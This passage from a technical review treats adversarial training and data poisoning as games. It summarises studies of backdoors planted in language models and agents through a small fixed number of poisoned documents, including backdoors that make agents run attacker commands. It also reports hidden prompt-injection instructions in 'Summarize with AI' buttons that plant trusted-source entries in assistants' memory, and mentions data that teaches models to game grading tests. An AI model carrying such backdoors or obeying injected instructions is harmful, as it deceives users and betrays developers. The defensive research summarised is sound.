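The gap depended on how many gradient steps the learner took between attacks. These digit experiments used five per round, but with one step, the two methods did about equally well, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. A simple explanation is that the gradient at the worst-case input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a learner who recomputes the attack before every step minimises that loss directly. In the one-weight example with a step size of 0.01, the weight moves towards zero from either side and then stays within about 0.03 of it. Neural-network training usually recomputes the attack at every step, so the proof of non-convergence applies less directly to it than to a learner who refits completely.

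Networks can still fit the simulated attacks too closely. In "robust overfitting", accuracy under attack peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes the fall to an imbalance between the players, in which the learner starts to memorise non-robust features after the cut. The paper connects this explanation to Balcan and colleagues' result but leaves a theoretical analysis of the dynamics in networks to future work.

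Outside the linear model, a pure equilibrium may not exist. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions, approximate equilibria exist if both the classifier and the attacker can randomise.

### Whether the game should be zero-sum

Brückner and Scheffer objected to zero-sum models because real attackers rarely want the exact opposite of what the learner wants. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object instead to the loss used in these models. They accept that the learner wants to minimise the number of errors and the attacker wants to maximise it. But because that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, in practice both players use a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Lowering this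 loss helps the learner because it is an upper bound on the error, but the attacker may raise an upper bound without causing any errors.

An attacker maximising cross-entropy can pick a harmless change to an image over one that causes an error. Suppose there are ten classes, and one change leaves the correct class with probability 11%, another class with 9% and the rest with 10% each. The classifier is still right, but the loss is 2.21. A second change gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%, which is an error with a loss of only 0.71, so the attacker picks the first. This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss then rises exactly when the correct class's lead shrinks.

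Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker its own objective. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the change to the image that most increases that class's score relative to the correct one, then uses the most successful of these changes. The learner still minimises cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and tested it with five attacks. The accuracies under attack reported below are the lowest across the five.

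| Training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| Separate objectives | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

The new method almost eliminates robust overfitting, but a learner who stops standard training at the right time does nearly as well. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting. But their attacker also makes nine searches per image instead of one, so it may be stronger, which would fit the explanation based on an imbalance between the players. Giving the standard attacker the same computation would help distinguish the two explanations. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the case for a non-zero-sum game.

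### Ordinary adversarial training against backdoors

In theory, adversarial training can both reveal a backdoor and remove it. Suppose an honest image has label $-1$ and a triggered copy has label $+1$. If the learner requires each training image's label to hold everywhere within distance $r$ of that image, and the two images are at most $2r$ apart, no classifier can satisfy this requirement for both. With enough poison, the worst-case training loss therefore stays high, and the learner can tell that something is wrong. If the loss becomes low, the trigger must not be affecting the classifier's output. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove results of this kind, assuming that the learner knows what kinds of trigger are possible and that a robust classifier exists for the honest data alone.

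They also prove that an attacker can plant a trigger in an undefended linear classifier with only a certain number of poisoned examples, which can be a vanishing share of a large dataset, if the trigger lies in an input direction absent from honest data.

In experiments, how well adversarial training defends against a backdoor depends on whether the simulated changes resemble the trigger. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. When the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, adversarial training with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel reduced attack success from 98.47% to 4.56%, but also reduced accuracy from 94.50% to 87.17%.

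The same defence did badly against a small checkerboard patch. Attack success rose with the radius up to 12/255, where it reached 100% and accuracy had dropped to about 80%. This is probably because small changes can erase faint natural features but not a high-contrast patch, so the patch becomes one of the few features the learner can rely on. That does not explain why attack success fell to nearly zero at 16/255, where accuracy was about 70%. Moving pixels slightly instead of changing their colours worked much better, leaving 3.03% attack success at 84.21% accuracy. Random movements that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left attack success at 44.98%.

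A defender does not know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined colour changes with pixel movements. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced average attack success from 97.24% to 2.44% and average accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, from about 76% to 57%, and one attack still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

Later attacks can avoid this defence. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes one such backdoor. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did not reduce the backdoor's success in any of three network designs, even though it made the networks more robust to ordinary evasion attacks.

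### Simulating a poisoner

The learner can simulate a poisoner instead of an evader. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) randomly splits each batch of training images into "poisons" and "targets". A simulated attacker alters the poisons so that training on them would push the model towards wrong answers on the targets. The learner then trains on both groups with their correct labels. The simulated attacker still uses the current weights and takes only five steps, so it optimises for the effect of the next update rather than for the finished model.

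The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen image. The attackers knew about the defence and prepared their poison on a model trained with it. For networks trained from scratch, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 90% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32% and training took 16 times as long. The 0% comes from 20 trials, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

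Another test retrained only the last layer of a network, with poison in 1% of the images:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |
| Simulated poisoning, half of each batch | 70% | 89.83% |
| Simulated poisoning, three quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.64% |
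| Filter based on unusual features | 0% | 92.09% |

Simulating the right kind of attack preserved far more accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. The filter did even better, although Geiping and colleagues gave it the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

Training against a stronger simulated attack did not always produce a better defence. Against backdoors with a small patch, Geiping and colleagues tried training on patches optimised to do the most harm. For a patch showing a logo, this barely changed the attack's success rate, from 79.68% to 79.86%. Pasting in random pieces of other training images instead lowered it to 25.62% with almost no loss of accuracy. They suspect that the worst patch is hard to find by gradient steps, in which case the optimised patches were not the most harmful ones.

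### False labels as a Stackelberg game

Adversarial training can also simulate an attacker who changes labels rather than inputs. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) train a kernel support vector machine, which stores a number for each training example measuring its influence on the boundary between the classes. In each round, the simulated attacker picks $k$ examples at random from the $2k$ most influential and flips their labels. The learner then takes one gradient step on the altered labels.

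Bal and colleagues make the game non-zero-sum by having the attacker maximise the influence of the examples it flips. An attacker who maximised the loss would flip points far from the decision boundary, which are easy to notice and which a support vector machine already tolerates well.

They prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium is stable if play starts close to it and the steps are small enough. Near the equilibrium, small changes in the weights do not alter which examples the attacker flips, so the learner faces a fixed dataset and its problem becomes ordinary minimisation. The argument requires a clear ranking of the examples, but ties are common in these models because a regularisation setting caps each example's influence. It also assumes an attacker who always flips the top $k$, whereas the algorithm chooses at random and keeps changing the labels even when the weights are close to equilibrium.

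On a synthetic set of 2,000 points in two dimensions, the defence barely lowered accuracy when the labels were clean (96.6% against 96.8%). With 20% false labels, it reached 86.5%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary support vector machine. One reason is that some of the simulated flips corrected labels that the real attacker had already falsified. Bal and colleagues estimate that their method corrects 25–35% of the false labels in this way.

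The gain was much smaller on IMDB film reviews, where the support vector machines used features from the language model RoBERTa. These are the accuracies at the end of training:

| False labels | RoBERTa alone | Ordinary support vector machine | With simulated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.10% | 91.13% | 91.13% |
| 25% | 86.12% | 88.86% | 88.96% |
| 40% | 77.17% | 85.84% | 86.36% |

At 40% false labels, the defended model is 9.2 points more accurate than RoBERTa, but 8.7 of those points come from the ordinary support vector machine and only about half a point comes from the game.

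Two recent surveys assess such defences differently. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) calls adversarial training a powerful remedy for most attacks, including the unlearnable examples of the previous section. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks. The experiments above are consistent with both surveys, because adversarial training works best when the real attack resembles the simulated one.

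### Attacker-defender training of language models

For language models, the simulated attacker can be another language model that learns during training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) trains an attacker model and a defender model together. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender, which sees only the rewritten prompt, should answer harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. A third model judges which of two answers is better. The attacker therefore chooses the defender's training inputs but, unlike someone poisoning human feedback, cannot corrupt the judgements.

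Paulus and colleagues also reject the zero-sum form, because an attacker whose reward was the negative of the defender's could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker gets its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make one kind of request look like the other.

Each player also pays a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. For a given prompt $x$, the defender chooses the probability $\pi(y)$ of each answer $y$ to maximise

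$$\sum_y\pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $R$ is the reward. In the idealised "tabular" case, the model can set these probabilities separately for every prompt. The reward term is then linear in the probabilities and has no curvature. The penalty contributes a second derivative of $-\beta/\pi(y)$, which is never above $-\beta$. The objective is therefore strongly concave and has one maximum,

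$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Paulus and colleagues argue that this solution does not depend on how often the attacker sends the prompt. Once the defender's answers are fixed, the attacker's problem has the same form and also has one solution, so the game has a unique Nash equilibrium.

The argument has a gap, because the reward depends on the original request, which the defender cannot see. If the attacker can turn both a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker does each. The attacker looks for such ambiguous prompts, although the rule against changing a request's meaning should make them rarer. With finitely many prompts and answers, an equilibrium still exists by the fixed-point argument, but uniqueness would need a further condition such as Rosen's. The tabular case also differs from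 a real network, whose weights affect its answers to all prompts at once and whose objective is not concave in those weights.

The penalty is also weak in practice. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, which in this framework means the judge prefers the better one 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, as in the experiments, the equilibrium defender is about 22,000 times as likely to give the better answer as the worse one.

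Paulus and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests disguised by known attacks, the share that produced harmful answers fell from 31.6% to 4.7% for Qwen and from 25.0% to 7.4% for Llama. Scores for general knowledge hardly changed. The main drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests. On WildJailbreak prompts that only look harmful, Qwen's compliance fell from 100% to 94.4% and Llama's from 98.8% to 69.9%, though Llama's compliance rose slightly on another test of this kind.

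They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that succeeded against Qwen on three test sets.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
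| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but averaging the models' weights helped much more. In the full method, copies of the models that use a running average of recent weights generate the prompts and answers used for training. This damps abrupt changes in either player. Unlike the averages in the product game, these averaged models influence later training.

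The experiments do not establish that the models reached an equilibrium. With ten attempts at each HarmBench request, the trained attacker still obtained harmful answers from the finished Qwen defender on 11.3% of requests, compared with 55.6% for the original model. Two other methods that adapt readable prompts to the defender succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%. A method that adds unreadable strings of characters succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than against a model from an earlier zero-sum approach (23.4%). The penalty keeps the simulated attacker close to natural language, so the defender never trained against such strings.

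## Evidence from language models and deployed systems

Most of the analyses so far measure the poisoning budget as a share of the training data. Language models learn from billions of words of web text, so even a small share is a lot of text. Experiments with backdoors in language models mostly contradict the idea that this share determines whether an attack succeeds, which would let a developer make poisoning harder just by collecting more clean text. In some of the experiments, clean data even helped the attacker.

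### Counting poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model write normally until it met a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish.

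Success was measured by how much the perplexity of the model's text, or how unpredictable it is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. An earlier pretraining experiment had given the attacker 0.1%, which would be about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. If the attack required a fixed share of the training data, the larger model would take about 20 times as many documents to attack as the smaller one, but Souly and colleagues found that it took no more.

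Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, while more clean text may dilute the poison. Because models and datasets grew together, these two effects could have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues checked this by also training the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. The results were similar, but the amount of text varied only fourfold.

Their experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, cover a wider one. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For $n$ examples, of which $\beta$ are poisoned, they fitted the formula

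$$\text{attack success rate}=\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{\beta}} .$$

According to this formula, making the dataset 100 times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from 32 to 37. The actual runs needed 50 to 90, so the formula predicts the trend more accurately than the number of examples.

### Why a count can matter more than a share

The ridge regression in the section on solvable models shows when the share stops mattering. The average output for a triggered input was

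$$\frac{\theta\alpha^2}{s^2+\lambda+\theta\alpha^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the poisoned share, $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger, $\lambda$ the ridge penalty and $s^2$ the variance of honest data in the trigger's direction. For a phrase that honest text never contains, $s^2=0$. Without a penalty, the output is then 1, the attacker's label, for any $\theta$ above zero. The clean data cannot outvote the poison because they contain no evidence about the trigger. Manoj and Blum's theorem on linear classifiers relies on the same fact.

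The formula describes the minimum of the loss, and how close training gets to that minimum depends on how many gradient steps involve the trigger. Suppose a single weight $v$ starts at 0 and multiplies a feature that is 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. Each step on a poisoned example closes a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the attacker's value of 1, and each step on a clean example leaves $v$ unchanged. After $m$ poisoned examples,

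$$v=1-(1-\eta)^m .$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the weight reaches 0.63 after 100 poisoned examples and 0.92 after 250, regardless of how many clean examples come in between.

Souly and colleagues also suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of successive gradient steps on poison, because poison packed densely into a few batches was less effective per example. Larger steps also helped the attacker. Raising the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

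Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights. This could not happen in the one-weight model, which, unlike a real network, stores the trigger in a weight of its own. Training on clean data after the poison can therefore protect a learner even where mixing clean data with the poison does not.

This reasoning does not extend to indiscriminate attacks, which aim to spoil a model's ordinary answers, because the clean examples directly counteract the poisoned ones. In the first section's measurement problem, one false value among 100 moved the average by 0.1. Among 10,000, it would move the average by only 0.001.

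When a backdoor needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, a data filter can remove most of them and still fail. If 250 are enough, a filter that removes 97% of 10,000 poisoned documents leaves 300, and the attack still works.

### Harder behaviours and uneven results

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned training data could make an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker. This behaviour is more dangerous than producing gibberish, which is easy to learn. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a task produced the command. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, the success rate rose with model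 size from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate rose from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%.

The attack weakened sharply with less poison. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, success was 20.0% at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 0.0005% run still used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, so 250 documents are not enough for every attack. Because the corpus size stayed the same, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

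The two teams' results also differ on whether later training removes a backdoor. Clean post-training left most of the backdoor's effect intact in Hu and colleagues' agents. Souly and colleagues reduced the success rate of their language-switching backdoor to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 examples, and to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model with 2,000. Their examples contradicted the backdoor by answering German questions in English. A developer who does not know what behaviour the attacker planted cannot write such examples.

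In 161 fine-tuning runs, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, decided whether a backdoor took hold. Clean data kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses but attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Training loss therefore didn't indicate how well the attack had worked, which fits the earlier point that many sets of weights can fit the same data equally well.

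*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that an attack that gives a model a hidden preference worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean training examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. This could be because success depends on the poisoned share of the data, which was 40% in both cases, or because both numbers of poisoned examples were already above a threshold. Varying the share while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed would distinguish the two explanations.

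The effect of model size is also unsettled. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no such pattern across models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In its tests, a backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost perfectly in the smallest models and well in the largest, but only 2–15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was, however, the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops it refusing harmful requests.

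### When clean data strengthen the poison

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that clean data either weaken poison or have no effect on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where clean data make the poison work. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, and an even smaller image classifier. For each model, they compared training on poisoned examples alone with training on a mixture that also included similar clean examples without the trigger. The table shows how often the trigger produced the unwanted behaviour in Qwen3-8B and in the image classifier.

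| Poisoned data | Behaviour tested | Poison alone | With clean data | Examples in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists written by a model told to speak German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean |
| Archaic bird names | Talks like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean |
| Answers that game a grading test | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% | 194 poisoned, 776 clean |
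| Digits 0–4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 500 poisoned, 9,000 clean |

Longer training does not explain the increase. In the first experiment, training on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture required still produced no German. Using 20 times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4.0% German answers. When the researchers held the dataset at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned.

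Clarke and colleagues explain this with a ridge regression that has two weights, $u$ for the training task (continuing a list of numbers, say) and $v$ for the trigger. There are $n_p$ poisoned examples, which contain both features, and $n_c$ clean ones, which contain only the task. Their model amounts to minimising

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are penalties on the two weights and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The solution for the trigger is

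$$v=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)} .$$

The trigger is only a name or a short phrase, so it needs a large weight to have any effect, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. With poison alone, the learner therefore attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which pushes $u$ towards zero, so the learner can fit the poisoned examples only through the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values ($a=50$, $c=1{,}500$ and $n_p=5{,}000$), $v$ is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. With unrelated clean data ($q=0$), $v$ stays at 0.03.

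As clean data become plentiful, $v$ approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. The same model can therefore produce both the dilution effect and a near-constant count, provided that $c$ does not grow with the dataset. It may also help explain why extra clean data made so little difference in one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. For every poisoned example, those datasets already included a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused, which provided the useful contrast. The extra clean data were a different kind of example, harmless instructions.

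By contrast, in the earlier kernel example, honest points that resembled the poisoned ones cancelled the attack. The kernel treated triggered and clean inputs as nearly the same, whereas the two-weight model can give the trigger its own weight. Matching clean data can therefore protect the learner or help the attacker, depending on how well the learner can distinguish the trigger from everything else.

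Clarke and colleagues used small models and did not test pretraining. The effect also depends on the optimiser. When they fine-tuned Gemma with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive optimiser, the model never answered in German, and the regression does not explain why. The poison was also sometimes harmful on its own. In the image experiment, a patch on digits 0 to 4 almost always produced a 7 with or without clean data, so the clean images only extended the backdoor to digits that had never carried the patch in training.

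The finding means that a developer who tests a batch of data by training on it alone can miss a backdoor that appears once the batch joins a larger dataset. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that screening can also fail because an attacker allowed repeated attempts can learn to produce harmful training data that pass the screen.

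### Attempts on deployed systems

Attackers have opportunities to poison real training sets. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the training data of their largest model. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text. Neither finding documents an actual attack.

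Several documented attempts to manipulate chatbots used other routes. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that Microsoft's security researchers found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking such a button tells the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. AI providers responded with stronger defences, and the prompts' effectiveness changed over time.

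Play that is still changing is not in equilibrium. Even if it settles, the attempts may continue, because the mixed equilibria described earlier include a steady rate of attacks. A single 60-day count cannot show whether the rate is steady. The game also differs from data poisoning because the instructions change the assistant's memory, not its weights.

BBC journalist Thomas Germain used live web search instead, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. He spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then repeated the claim. Google replied that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam, and OpenAI said it works to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools. Google's figure offers little reassurance, because one false page is enough. Germain could also see the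 result and revise the page, whereas someone poisoning pretraining data has to wait for the next model and may never learn which documents had an effect.

Some groups target training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community about data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. It also reports that misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a page it has retrieved, so this incident is not evidence that any model learned the claim in training.

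TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make future models less useful, which is also the goal of the Poison Fountain project in the first section. AI companies respond by filtering and reviewing their data. The finding about 250 documents does not apply to these activists because they want to do indiscriminate damage, and the large volume of clean text makes that damage harder to do.

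Artists use tools such as Nightshade to alter their images slightly before posting them, which makes the images harder for AI systems to learn from. The artist commits first, and the developer can choose a training method later. In laboratory tests of similar protections, learners often recovered much of the lost accuracy by compressing the images or starting from a pretrained network. TechRadar gives no measurements of how Nightshade or the activists' material has affected a commercial model, so there is no evidence of whether or where this contest has settled.

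### Gaps in the public record

A working backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. A lack of reported backdoors in commercial models therefore doesn't show whether they are rare or merely undetected. Most attempts that become public have visible effects or come from people who want attention.

To test whether play is at an equilibrium, an observer also needs to know what each side wants. The goal is fairly clear in Microsoft's case, because the hidden instructions are requests for recommendations. The artists' goals are less clear. If the developer filters out the altered images, an artist who wants to damage the model has failed, but one who only wants to keep the images out of training has succeeded.

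The effect of a defence is equally hard to judge from public events. If a planted falsehood does not appear in the next model, the developer's filter may have removed it, clean text may have outweighed it, or the falsehood may have been too weak to matter anyway. A developer could distinguish these explanations by training two otherwise identical models on the same web crawl, one with the filter and one without. To limit cost, the developer would probably train small models, but the results could then understate the danger, since attack success rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments.
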